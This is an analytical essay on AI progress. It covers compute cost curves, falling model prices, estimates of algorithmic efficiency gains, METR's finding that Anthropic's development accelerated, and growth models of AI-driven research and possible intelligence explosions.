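Earlier METR data were more favourable to the models, which cost far less than people on the tasks they completed, including longer ones. That comparison counted only successful runs, so it understates the models' cost on tasks they often fail. Ord's chart dates from the release of GPT-5, so it doesn't include costs for the longer tasks that newer models complete.

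### Falling prices and rising bills

In *The Price of Progress*, first released in November 2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2026) collected a larger set of token prices, from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged. Their main results cover models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

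| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME-style mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the trend as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price each year. The estimate for software tasks uses 13 data points and is compatible with no fall. On GPQA, prices fell faster for high scores (31-fold a year in the top group) than for low ones (1.7-fold).

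Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Prices per token mostly fell, but the best models were larger and reasoned for longer.

Both trends can hold because the price falls for a fixed score, while the cost rises for a record that keeps improving. For example, better methods and chips might make every score ten times cheaper within a year, while the new record takes 100 times as much inference as the old one. Running the record holder would then cost ten times as much as it did a year earlier, even though matching last year's record would cost only a tenth as much. If methods and prices had stood still, a year's improvement would have raised the running cost between 15- and 180-fold, based on the two measured ranges combined.

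About half of the progress on GPQA, measured on a logarithmic scale, was associated with higher spending. Among the models in the main sample, the odds of a correct answer rose about 3.7-fold a year, but they only doubled each year when the cost of running the benchmark was held constant. In mathematics and software, that share was only 15% to 20%. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL improved those skills without directly raising the cost of using the models.

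The estimate of one half depends on the choice of models. In a sample of only the seven record holders on GPQA, controlling for price made no difference. But seven models are too few to separate the effect of price from that of time, because price rose over time. The larger sample includes many small, cheap models, whose progress may not reflect that of the most capable ones.

### A high-order term in the cost of use

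These figures suggest that high running costs delay the spread of an ability more than they prevent it. If prices at a fixed score fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a task that costs 100 times too much becomes affordable in two to three years. A customer with a fixed budget still sees progress, but at a slower rate. If the record holder's running cost triples each year while prices at a fixed score fall fivefold, the best model that customer can afford improves about 60% as fast as the record. Across the full ranges, the figure runs from 36% to 68%, which fits the finding that GPQA progress at constant cost was about half as fast.

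A hidden term would make that percentage shrink over time, because each new record would need a larger increase in spending than the last. Gundlach and colleagues couldn't have detected this, because they had only 19 months of prices and assumed in their regression that cost grows as a constant power of the odds. On GPQA that power is about four, so doubling the odds of a correct answer at any given time multiplies the cost by about 16.

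Prices since then don't suggest that a hidden term has come to dominate the cost. GPT-5.5 ranked first on a broad index of benchmarks in April 2026 and cost only about 20% more to run than GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026). Its price per token had doubled, but it used about 40% fewer tokens. At medium effort, it matched Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort for a quarter of the cost.

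The most important gap in the evidence is still about long tasks, because they use many more tokens than a puzzle or an exam question. METR could fill this gap by plotting the hourly cost of each model at its time horizon against the model's release date. If hourly costs rose faster with each doubling of the horizon, even after METR had tuned the software around each agent to avoid waste, that would be good evidence for a high-order term.

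## Algorithmic progress: how far better methods move the curve

Steeply rising compute requirements limit progress only while methods stay the same. Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach any given performance, some by a constant factor and others by lowering the exponent of its growth. These two kinds of improvement can look identical in a small experiment even if their effects differ enormously at larger scale.

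### Dividing the cost and changing the exponent

Suppose reaching performance P takes P⁶ units of compute, which is about as steep as the pretraining scaling laws if P is one over the reducible loss. Method A divides the compute needed at every performance level by ten, while Method B lowers the exponent from six to five.

| Performance P | Old method | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | 100,000 | 100,000 |
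| 100 | 1 trillion | 100 billion | 10 billion |

At P = 10, methods A and B both reduce the compute needed by a factor of ten. At P = 100, method A reduces it by a factor of ten and method B by a factor of 100. Doubling P multiplies the compute needed by 64 under the old method and method A, and by 32 under method B.

Method A also does little about a hidden term. In the two-term example at the start, if the whole cost were divided by ten, a developer could reach the bend with a budget of 6.3 instead of 63, but the bend would still be at a P of about 32. To move the bend to a higher P, a method has to reduce the high-order term by more than the rest of the cost.

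### Accounting for a factor of 22,000

Ho and colleagues estimate that compute needs halved every eight months, for a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Their uncertainty range for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold. They inferred the rate from hundreds of published language models, and because the later models were usually larger too, it is hard to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of size.

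Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which methods produced the gain. They trained a small transformer, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer, the encoding of token positions, and the rescaling of numbers between layers. Most of these swaps changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

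Gains from separate methods also overlap. Multiplying them, including the one from replacing an older type of network with a transformer, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but all the methods together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenizers brings the total to about 76-fold. That leaves a factor of about 290 to explain.

The older network is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law relating reducible loss to compute.

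| Network | Scaling exponent | Compute to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 times |
| Transformer with early components | 0.089 | about 2,400 times |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |

The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, from 7.9-fold at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29-fold at 2.5. Extrapolating the fits to about 10²² operations, a typical large budget in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. A forecaster who had measured only LSTMs in 2016 would have expected a far steeper curve than the one developers later followed.

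The scaling laws in all three rows are steeper than those fitted to Hoffmann's runs, in which halving the reducible loss takes 49 to 91 times the compute. Hoffmann's runs used different text and a different tokenizer, and another study that used the same tokenizer as Gundlach and colleagues found exponents close to theirs. The difference between the networks is probably more reliable than any of the absolute figures.

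### A hidden term that came from bad advice

The other gain that grows with scale came from correcting how developers split compute between model size and data. Kaplan's team had advised spending most of any extra compute on larger models, but Hoffmann's team found that data should grow as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues assumed Hoffmann's law was correct and calculated how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's advice. The waste is almost nothing at 10¹⁹ operations and a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget. Their formula gives factors of about 7 at 10²³ operations and 46 at 10²⁵.

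Under Kaplan's advice, the number of parameters grows as the 0.73 power of compute C and the data as the 0.27 power. With Hoffmann's constants, the reducible loss R is then roughly

R = 28,700/C^0.25 + 20.3/C^0.076

The first part comes from the model's limited size and the second from its limited data. Below about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, the first part is larger, and the compute needed grows as roughly the fourth power of 1/R. Far above that, the second part dominates and the exponent approaches 13.

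This bend in the curve is almost exactly what the hypothesis describes, since small experiments would barely show it and it gets worse with every increase in budget. But it came from how developers divided their compute, and they could remove it by training smaller models on more text. Nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's advice, so it is unclear how much compute was wasted in practice.

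Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360-fold up to 2023, about a seventh of Ho's figure. The transformer and the corrected recipe make up 88% of their total on a logarithmic scale.

The total is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, which took three days on eight chips. The 2023 compute budget is tens of thousands of times larger than that of any run. Even if the fits are exactly right at 10¹⁶ operations, a 25% error in the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents could put the total anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. However, the conclusion that most of the gain depends on scale held up across the variations tested.

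### Progress compared with what?

If an efficiency gain grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that use identical methods, each trained with more compute than the last. Measured against LSTMs, the series becomes 63% more efficient every year, even though the methods stay the same. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold because it comes only from the mixture-of-experts design, whose benefit doesn't grow with scale.

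Developers with small budgets gained much less. At 10¹⁶ operations, better methods may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20 over the whole period, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues expect from a decade of improving hardware.

Part of Ho's rate is the transformer's growing advantage over older networks, which the transformer's own scaling law already includes. An effective-compute forecast that starts from that law and multiplies by Ho's rate therefore counts that advantage twice.

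If compute stopped growing, much of the measured algorithmic progress would stop too. Researchers might also find new methods more slowly, because a method that helps only at large scale can look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test.

### Byrnes's lower estimate

Steven Byrnes goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, where he estimates that changes to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and the corrected recipe, have improved compute efficiency less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year. If the compute required grows as the 5.6th power of 1/R, a developer with a fixed budget would at that rate cut the reducible loss by less than 5% a year, compared with 17% at Ho's rate.

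Byrnes attributes the rest of the improvement to other sources, including better data, methods that make long contexts practical, RL, and software tuned to particular chips. Gains from tuning are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. They are also easy to count twice. If a company buys more chips and its chip utilization drops from 60% to 40%, engineers who bring it back to 60% might record a 1.5-fold gain from better methods. But a forecaster who assumed the new chips would run at 60% has already counted that gain. Byrnes suspects that this kind of double counting inflates Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess that better methods yield a gain of about fourfold a year.

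As a check, he divides up the 600-fold fall in cost between GPT-2 and nanochat. He guesses that better data contributed a factor of 8, cheaper hardware 6, the learning method 5 and tuning 2.5. Data may matter so much here because the comparison uses questions about knowledge and reasoning, and nanochat was trained on selected educational text.

In the replies, one commenter listed 15 methods in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, and put the gain from the Muon optimizer alone at about twofold. A co-author answered that the paper covers only the period up to mid-2023. Some of the replies led Byrnes to raise his own estimate from three- to fivefold up to tenfold. The same commenter collected figures showing that large training runs used between 30% and 55% of their chips' capacity from 2019 to 2025. That narrow range supports Byrnes's view that tuning mostly keeps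 up with larger clusters.

The commenter also pointed out that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two 2023 model families on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute. No published method explains the difference. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books, so better data could be the cause. Public evidence often can't separate the effects of better data from those of better methods.

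Another reader objected that RL should count as algorithmic progress, because it lets a small model match a larger one that lacks it. The objection is reasonable if the question is how fast AI becomes more capable, but Byrnes was disputing claims about pretraining efficiency, and RL barely reduces pretraining loss. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models has about the same effect as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although reasoning models cost more to run.

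Byrnes's estimate may still be too low, since it relies heavily on small experiments that could miss gains at large scale. But according to Byrnes's post, Anson Ho, who led the original study, largely accepts the main argument, which is about scale.

### Has any method improved the exponent since the transformer?

The table of exponents suggests that changes to the transformer between 2017 and 2023 had little effect on its slope. The early and modern versions have exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, close enough that Gundlach and colleagues treat the two as scaling alike. They also found little difference in slope between two common optimizers.

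In *Fast and Simplex*, Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Meta, also conclude from earlier research that most changes to the architecture or optimizer lower the error without meaningfully changing the exponent. The exceptions they cite all involve changing the data, but they present a change to attention as another exception.

Ordinary attention compares a query with one key at a time. In 2-simplicial attention, every token has two keys and two values, and the model scores the query against pairs of keys, one from each set:

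1. It multiplies the query, the first key and the second key together, number by number, and adds up the products.
2. It converts the scores for all the pairs into shares that add up to one.
3. It multiplies the two values belonging to each pair and blends the results in those shares.

Such a model can directly test for relations among three tokens, for example whether three numbers in a list add up to zero. Roy and colleagues prove that a single attention unit using a variant of this scoring can solve such a problem.

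The new attention's computation grows faster with context length. A text of n tokens has n² pairs of keys for each of n queries, so the work grows as n³, and doubling the text multiplies it by eight, compared with four for ordinary attention. For the last token in a million-token text, the model would have to score a trillion pairs. Roy and colleagues therefore limit each query to 512 keys from one set and 32 from the other, or 16,384 pairs. The work then grows in proportion to the text and equals that of ordinary attention for a text of about 48,000 tokens. They used the new attention in every fourth layer.

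They trained three pairs of mixture-of-experts models on the same number of tokens and measured their loss on the answers to four benchmarks. The new models were no better than the ordinary ones with 1 billion active parameters, but their loss was 0.5% to 2.3% lower with 3.5 billion.

| Benchmark | Exponent, ordinary attention | Exponent, 2-simplicial attention |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.142 | 0.168 |
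| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 0.126 | 0.136 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.172 | 0.184 |

On GSM8K, halving the loss would take 132 times as many parameters with ordinary attention and about 61 times as many with the new kind. That would be a large change in slope, but the gain at the sizes tested is small. The largest model's loss is 2.3% lower with the new attention, about the same improvement as ordinary attention would get from 17% more parameters. If the fitted exponents held for a model 100 times larger, ordinary attention would need about 2.8 times as many parameters to match it.

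The evidence for a better exponent is weak. Each fit is a straight line through three points, and on MMLU and MBPP the advantage was smaller at 3.5 billion active parameters than at 2 billion. Roy and colleagues also left out the loss floor, which can distort exponents badly. The exponents are for parameter count, not compute, and the new attention needs more compute than the old on texts shorter than 48,000 tokens, so a comparison at equal compute would be less favourable. The method seems most useful to a developer who is running out of text and has spare compute.

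Better data may be a more promising way to change the slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Sorscher and colleagues (2022) in which choosing the right training examples made the error fall exponentially with the amount of data instead of following a power law. But they add that most older collections of web text are within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, so ordinary improvements in data have behaved more like method A.

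### Faster progress since 2024

Progress can continue without a better exponent if constant-factor gains arrive quickly enough. The capability indices give some idea of whether these gains are fast enough, but they measure the combined effect of methods, compute and longer reasoning.

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores on its index between December 2021 and December 2025. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by 15 afterwards. The second rate could be from 1.3 to 3.1 times the first, and the turning point could be as early as March 2023. Only 17 models set a record in that time, and Epoch AI didn't test whether a smoothly accelerating curve would fit as well as the two lines. In a broader comparison of reasoning models with other models, Epoch AI found a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as fast.

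If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, as Epoch AI estimates, each tenfold increase came with about 12 points before the turn and 22 after it. A hidden term in the compute needed for training should have reduced the gain per tenfold increase. However, the extra points also required more compute after training, because reasoning models use more every time they answer.

Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data on training and on unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the company's own index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

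The public indices showed no such break in 2026, which is partly a matter of which models they include. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration is clearer with the unreleased models included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.)

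METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute was still growing and contributing to progress, but its growth had not sped up. Earlier in 2026, *Over eight months of progress in two* had suggested more training compute as one likely reason for Anthropic's jump in capability, while Anthropic credited human research. These accounts are compatible, since a larger training run can improve one model without changing the long-term growth of compute. METR also thinks that causes other than AI assistance were important in late 2025.

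METR considers AI assistance the main cause of the current pace and puts its share at around 80%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but calls that number very uncertain. Employees estimated speed-ups in their own work as high as 12-fold. METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and informally, and because a faster researcher doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree.

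METR lists several reasons why the doubling could be misleading. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. The figure could also understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute for training and experiments, or data over the next 12 months. This is only weak evidence against a high-order term that is about to dominate, because METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it got more information and is not confident in its conclusion.

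Outsiders can't check the reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. METR saw data that included the history of Anthropic's efficiency gains in pretraining and RL. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the new methods flattened the company's cost curve or only lowered it. If they only lowered it, Anthropic has to keep finding more of them to maintain its pace. Models of self-accelerating growth address how long AI-assisted research can do that.

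## Growth models: whether a steep cost curve makes progress slow

A cost curve shows how much each gain in performance costs. How soon the gain arrives also depends on how fast budgets grow, how fast methods improve, and how much of the research is done by AI systems.

### From cost to gains per year

Suppose reaching performance P costs P^k, and developers multiply their spending by g every year. Performance then grows by a factor of g^(1/k) a year. This is still exponential growth, but the doubling time is k times as long as that of spending. If compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, which gives these results:

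| Cost of performance P | Yearly gain in P | Time for P to double |
|---|---|---|
| P | 300% | 6 months |
| P² | 100% | 1 year |
| P^6.5 | 24% | 3 years and 3 months |
| P^10 | 15% | 5 years |
| P^20 | 7% | 10 years |
| 10^P | 0.6 units | twice as long each time |

The 6.5th power comes from the steepest of the pretraining scaling laws that include a loss floor, with P defined as one over the reducible loss. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods stay fixed, the reducible loss falls about 19% a year. If better methods raise the growth in effective compute to 12-fold a year, the reducible loss falls about 32% a year.

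A hidden term would move developers to a lower row of the table. Going from the 6.5th power to the 10th, roughly the change that data movement might cause, would cut the yearly gain from 24% to 15%. That is a significant loss, but progress becomes linear only in the last row, where cost is exponential.

A slowdown in spending is probably the greater danger. If budgets for training runs stopped growing, compute would grow only about 1.4-fold a year as chips became cheaper, according to one forum estimate. On the 6.5th-power curve, the reducible loss would then fall about 5% a year and take more than 13 years to halve.

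### Intelligence as a logarithm

People often describe the cost of AI as exponential. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, mainly training compute, data and inference compute. On this view, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so exponentially growing resources produce linear progress.

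Altman's statement may be the 6.5th-power law on a different scale. If intelligence is measured as the logarithm of one over the reducible loss, that law makes it rise in exact proportion to the logarithm of compute. His statement therefore adds evidence of slow progress only if there is an independent reason to measure intelligence that way.

Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

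This argument depends mostly on the claim about value. If each step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the last, it must eventually be worth about ten times as much too, or investors will stop paying for it. If value grew only fivefold with each step, it would fall behind cost. Altman gave no data for his stronger claim that value grows super-exponentially, which would mean that the multiple itself keeps rising.

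### A price in IQ points

IQ might provide an independent scale. A forum essay from 2026 reasons as follows:

1. On a typical AI benchmark, the best score rises from 10% to 90% in about a year, while effective compute grows roughly tenfold.
2. On a typical question in one kind of IQ test, the chance of a correct answer rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points.
3. If these two rises are comparable, a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points.

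The essay's author calls this a rough guess and gives a range of 25 to 100 points. At 50 points per order of magnitude, going from IQ 100 to IQ 1000 would take 18 orders of magnitude more effective compute, or between 9 and 36 across the full range. The author doubts that 18 are available. Chips might improve by about five orders of magnitude before they reach a physical limit on heat, and better algorithms might add another five.

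The first step is the weakest. It attributes all measured yearly progress to effective training compute, although reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also grew enormously in those years. The essay's only direct measurement is also much lower. On IQ questions kept off the internet, the best models rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in mid-2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. The author thinks this measurement understates progress because AI abilities are so uneven.

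One commenter also argued that the curves look alike by design, since nobody releases a benchmark that models have already mastered, and designers choose a mix of difficulties that will last a while. The curves would have much the same shape however fast AI improved. The author replied that the curves are symmetrical only when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and that this makes it the natural scale. This is a reasonable defence of the logarithm, but it doesn't support the figure of 50 points.

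Another commenter pointed out that small models trained to imitate larger ones don't seem less intelligent by the 30 to 100 IQ points one might expect from the exchange rate. The author answered that imitation is an unusually efficient way to train. A third commenter asked what extra intelligence is worth, since returns vary so much from task to task, and the author agreed that nobody knows how many valuable tasks there are at each level of difficulty.

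Even if the exchange rate is right, linear growth in IQ can mean rapid growth in ability. Raising the success rate on a problem from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds of success by 81. By the essay's figures, a tenfold increase in effective compute does this, so the odds grow roughly as the square of effective compute. If a person solves a problem half the time, a system 100 points above them would fail on it about once in 6,600 attempts. The author expects such a system to beat people reliably in any conflict where intelligence matters. At the guessed rate, gaining 100 points would take about two years.

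### Naam's case against a runaway

So far, people have supplied the budgets and the research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The novelist Ramez Naam argued against a sudden explosion in two guest posts on a fellow novelist's blog in early 2014. He accepts that machines more intelligent than people are possible in principle, but told Gizmodo, in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity*, that they are much harder to build and further away than enthusiasts believe.

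His main example was computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard, because even the fastest and crudest methods take four times the work for a molecule twice the size. Suppose designing a mind is similar, so that the work grows as the square of the new mind's intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can do twice the work, which is enough to design a mind 1.4 times as intelligent as the team. That mind would be only 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it.

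In the second post, Naam presented a spreadsheet in which a reader had tried several levels of difficulty. Naam reported that growth converged in almost every case where difficulty rose faster than intelligence. In a friendly rebuttal, *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, Hertling (2014) compared the question to the Drake equation for extraterrestrial life, which multiplies several probabilities that nobody knows well.

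### Growth when AI does the research

Naam defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research, which makes it possible to work out the growth directly:

1. Reaching intelligence I takes a total research effort proportional to I^k.
2. A small further gain, dI, therefore takes an effort proportional to I^(k−1)·dI.
3. The AI does research at a speed proportional to I.
4. Dividing the effort by the speed gives the time needed, so dI/dt is proportional to I^(2−k).

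In the table, intelligence starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of one unit a year.

| Difficulty | Growth | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | exponential | 2.7 | 22,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| k = 2 | linear | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| k = 3 | square root of time | 1.7 | 4.6 | 14 |
| exponential | roughly the logarithm of time | 1.9 | 4.6 | 7.4 |

Naam is right that difficulty of order two rules out a runaway. Any order above one does, because growth is then slower than exponential. Below order one, intelligence would become infinite in a finite time, so the model must fail before then.

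But on all of these curves, intelligence eventually passes any given level, although with exponential difficulty the wait becomes extremely long. The same growth rates appear in the appendix to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026).

Intelligence converges to a limit only under another assumption. Suppose every AI has to design its successor from scratch, with the same computing power and the same time, and that an AI of intelligence 1 can design one of intelligence 2. With difficulty of order two, an AI of intelligence I can then design one of intelligence 2√I. The sequence runs 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and approaches 4. An AI that could build on earlier work, or take longer, would get past 4.

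Gwern similarly objects in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that an AI could copy itself with very few resources, so it would never have to settle for a successor 70% as intelligent. Gwern also attributes the convergence to the assumption that computation is fixed. The same relationship could instead mean that each doubling of intelligence requires steeply more computation, with no apparent upper limit.

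If research effort is proportional to compute times intelligence, and compute grows fourfold a year, intelligence eventually grows exponentially for any difficulty order k above 1, by a factor of 4^(1/(k−1)) a year. When k is 3, intelligence doubles every year, whereas with fixed compute it grows only as the square root of time.

Having AI do the research speeds up growth less when the order k is higher. Without this feedback, the yearly growth factor would be 4^(1/k). The feedback raises yearly growth from twofold to fourfold at order two, but only from 24% to 29% at order 6.5.

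### Gwern's other replies

Gwern treats Naam's posts as part of a broader argument that hard problems will keep AI from mattering much. He lists its premises and disputes most of them:

- Most important problems are intractable. Gwern replies that the proofs concern exact answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a classic intractable problem, yet programs have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the best possible length.
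- The best solver can handle only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Complexity theory leaves out constant factors, and better code and specialised chips can make a program orders of magnitude faster. A capable AI could also obtain more computers.
- Slightly better solutions bring only slightly larger rewards. In a race or a market, a small lead can win everything. Human brains have about 113 times as many neurons as cats' brains, surely with diminishing returns, but people have transformed the planet.
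- Small rewards have small long-term effects. Gwern answers that advantages add up. A chess program that wins 94% of its games against the world's best player would win 99.8% of five-game matches.
- If each AI has little effect, all of them together do too. But companies can copy software, and millions of AI workers with only human ability would still change society.

These are good replies to the claim that steeply rising difficulty would make AI unimportant. They are less useful for predicting how fast AI will improve, because approximate solutions and faster chips may leave k unchanged.

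Nobody has measured k for intelligence itself. Another forum essay suggests why it might be about two for language models. A model twice as intelligent may need twice as much training text, and the AI that writes this text may cost twice as much to run, so the text would cost four times as much. Commenters objected that a model can also learn from problems with checkable answers, as in reinforcement learning, so the argument probably overstates the difficulty in mathematics and programming.

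### Returns to software research

Researchers can measure efficiency more easily than intelligence. If better software halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many, and the extra researchers can improve the software further. This feedback doesn't depend on how steeply the loss curve rises, because the new researchers don't need to be more intelligent than the old ones.

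Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines what happens if AI can do all the research while the hardware stays the same. The result depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows. r is equal to 1/k in the growth equation above, with efficiency in place of intelligence.

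They illustrate this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After the first two papers, efficiency doubles and the chips can run two such AIs. What happens next depends on how many papers each further doubling takes:

| Papers needed for successive doublings | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 months | progress slows |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 months | steady exponential growth |
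| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 months | progress accelerates |

In the last case, the doubling time would fall to zero after eight months. Physical limits would prevent this, and r would fall as progress approached them.

Estimates of r come from comparing past efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. In other fields, its central estimates run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson also allow for improvements that these figures leave out, such as better fine-tuning and entirely new abilities, and their best guess is about 1 to 4.

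Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would rise about 30-fold in a little under a year, a pace Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to the recent growth in AI capacity from software, hardware and spending combined.

### The compute bottleneck

All these estimates come from periods when researchers also had more computing power every year. If new ideas came mainly from larger experiments, a growing number of AI researchers on fixed hardware would spend much of their time waiting for chips, so Eth and Davidson lower their range for r to about 0.5 to 2. In the growth equation, the bottom of this range gives linear growth and the top gives runaway growth.

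They also see ways around the bottleneck. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and researchers can often learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers might also choose experiments more carefully and catch errors before running each one.

One of their open questions was whether past advances had depended on growing hardware, and later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many did. At a small fixed budget, they found a gain of perhaps 20-fold, which is about 30% as many doublings as Ho's 22,000-fold gain. If the same proportion applied to the image-recognition estimate, r would fall from 1.4 to about 0.4. This comparison is rough, because the budget was tiny and the 20-fold figure leaves out improvements after pretraining, but it favours the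 lower half of Forethought's range.

Training time is a second bottleneck. Leading models take months to train, so a better method can't immediately produce a better AI researcher. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could let them cut a training run to a third of its length and still get ten times the effective compute.

Ord shows that this delay matters more than the usual equations suggest. In a continuous equation, growth can reach infinity in finite time because the feedback acts instantly. If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into a year, so growth can't reach infinity in finite time. It can still be faster than exponential for a while, but if each round multiplies ability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter.

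Ord also describes a hidden term in this kind of growth. If dI/dt = aI − aI²/K, the second term reduces growth by only 1% when I is a hundredth of K, but stops it entirely when I reaches K. This term puts a ceiling on I, which a high-order term in a cost curve does not.

If the software loop is too weak on its own, two slower loops might reinforce it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes them: AI also improves chip technology and, eventually, chip production. The chip production loop has the longest delays because it requires new factories.

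METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that AI is already speeding up research. This doesn't show whether r is above 1, because compute was still growing, people were still doing much of the work, and a single doubling of the pace could happen in either case.

### A forecast with slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the compute bottleneck to its extreme. They assume that algorithmic progress depends only on the computing power available for experiments, so adding researchers, human or AI, doesn't help. This excludes a software explosion from the start. Their argument has three steps:

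1. Time horizon depends on effective compute.
2. Ideas get harder to find, so methods improve at a steady rate only if compute for experiments also grows at a steady rate.
3. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew exponentially. If training and experiments each receive a constant share of the compute, the time horizon must be a power of effective compute.

In the model, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. When the model includes contributions from human researchers, halving compute growth still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%.

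A comparison of models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, tested the third step. The time horizon rose as roughly the 0.45 power of training compute, after adjusting for how well each model's size matched its training data. Doubling the horizon therefore took about 4.6 times the compute. This means compute grew as about the 2.2nd power of task length, compared with the 6.5th power derived from the pretraining laws by assuming that errors fall in proportion to the reducible loss. That assumption looks too pessimistic for these models, although most of the time horizons were estimated from benchmark scores.

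The largest models fell slightly below the straight line. Part of the shortfall came from Llama, which used the same training text at every size, but a slight bend remained after adjusting for this. A hidden term would produce such a bend, but two model families are too few to establish the pattern, and Whitfill and colleagues regard it as weak evidence.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, which grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. In the forecast, models complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend. The slight bend lengthens the delays, for example from two years to seven for one-week tasks at 50% reliability.

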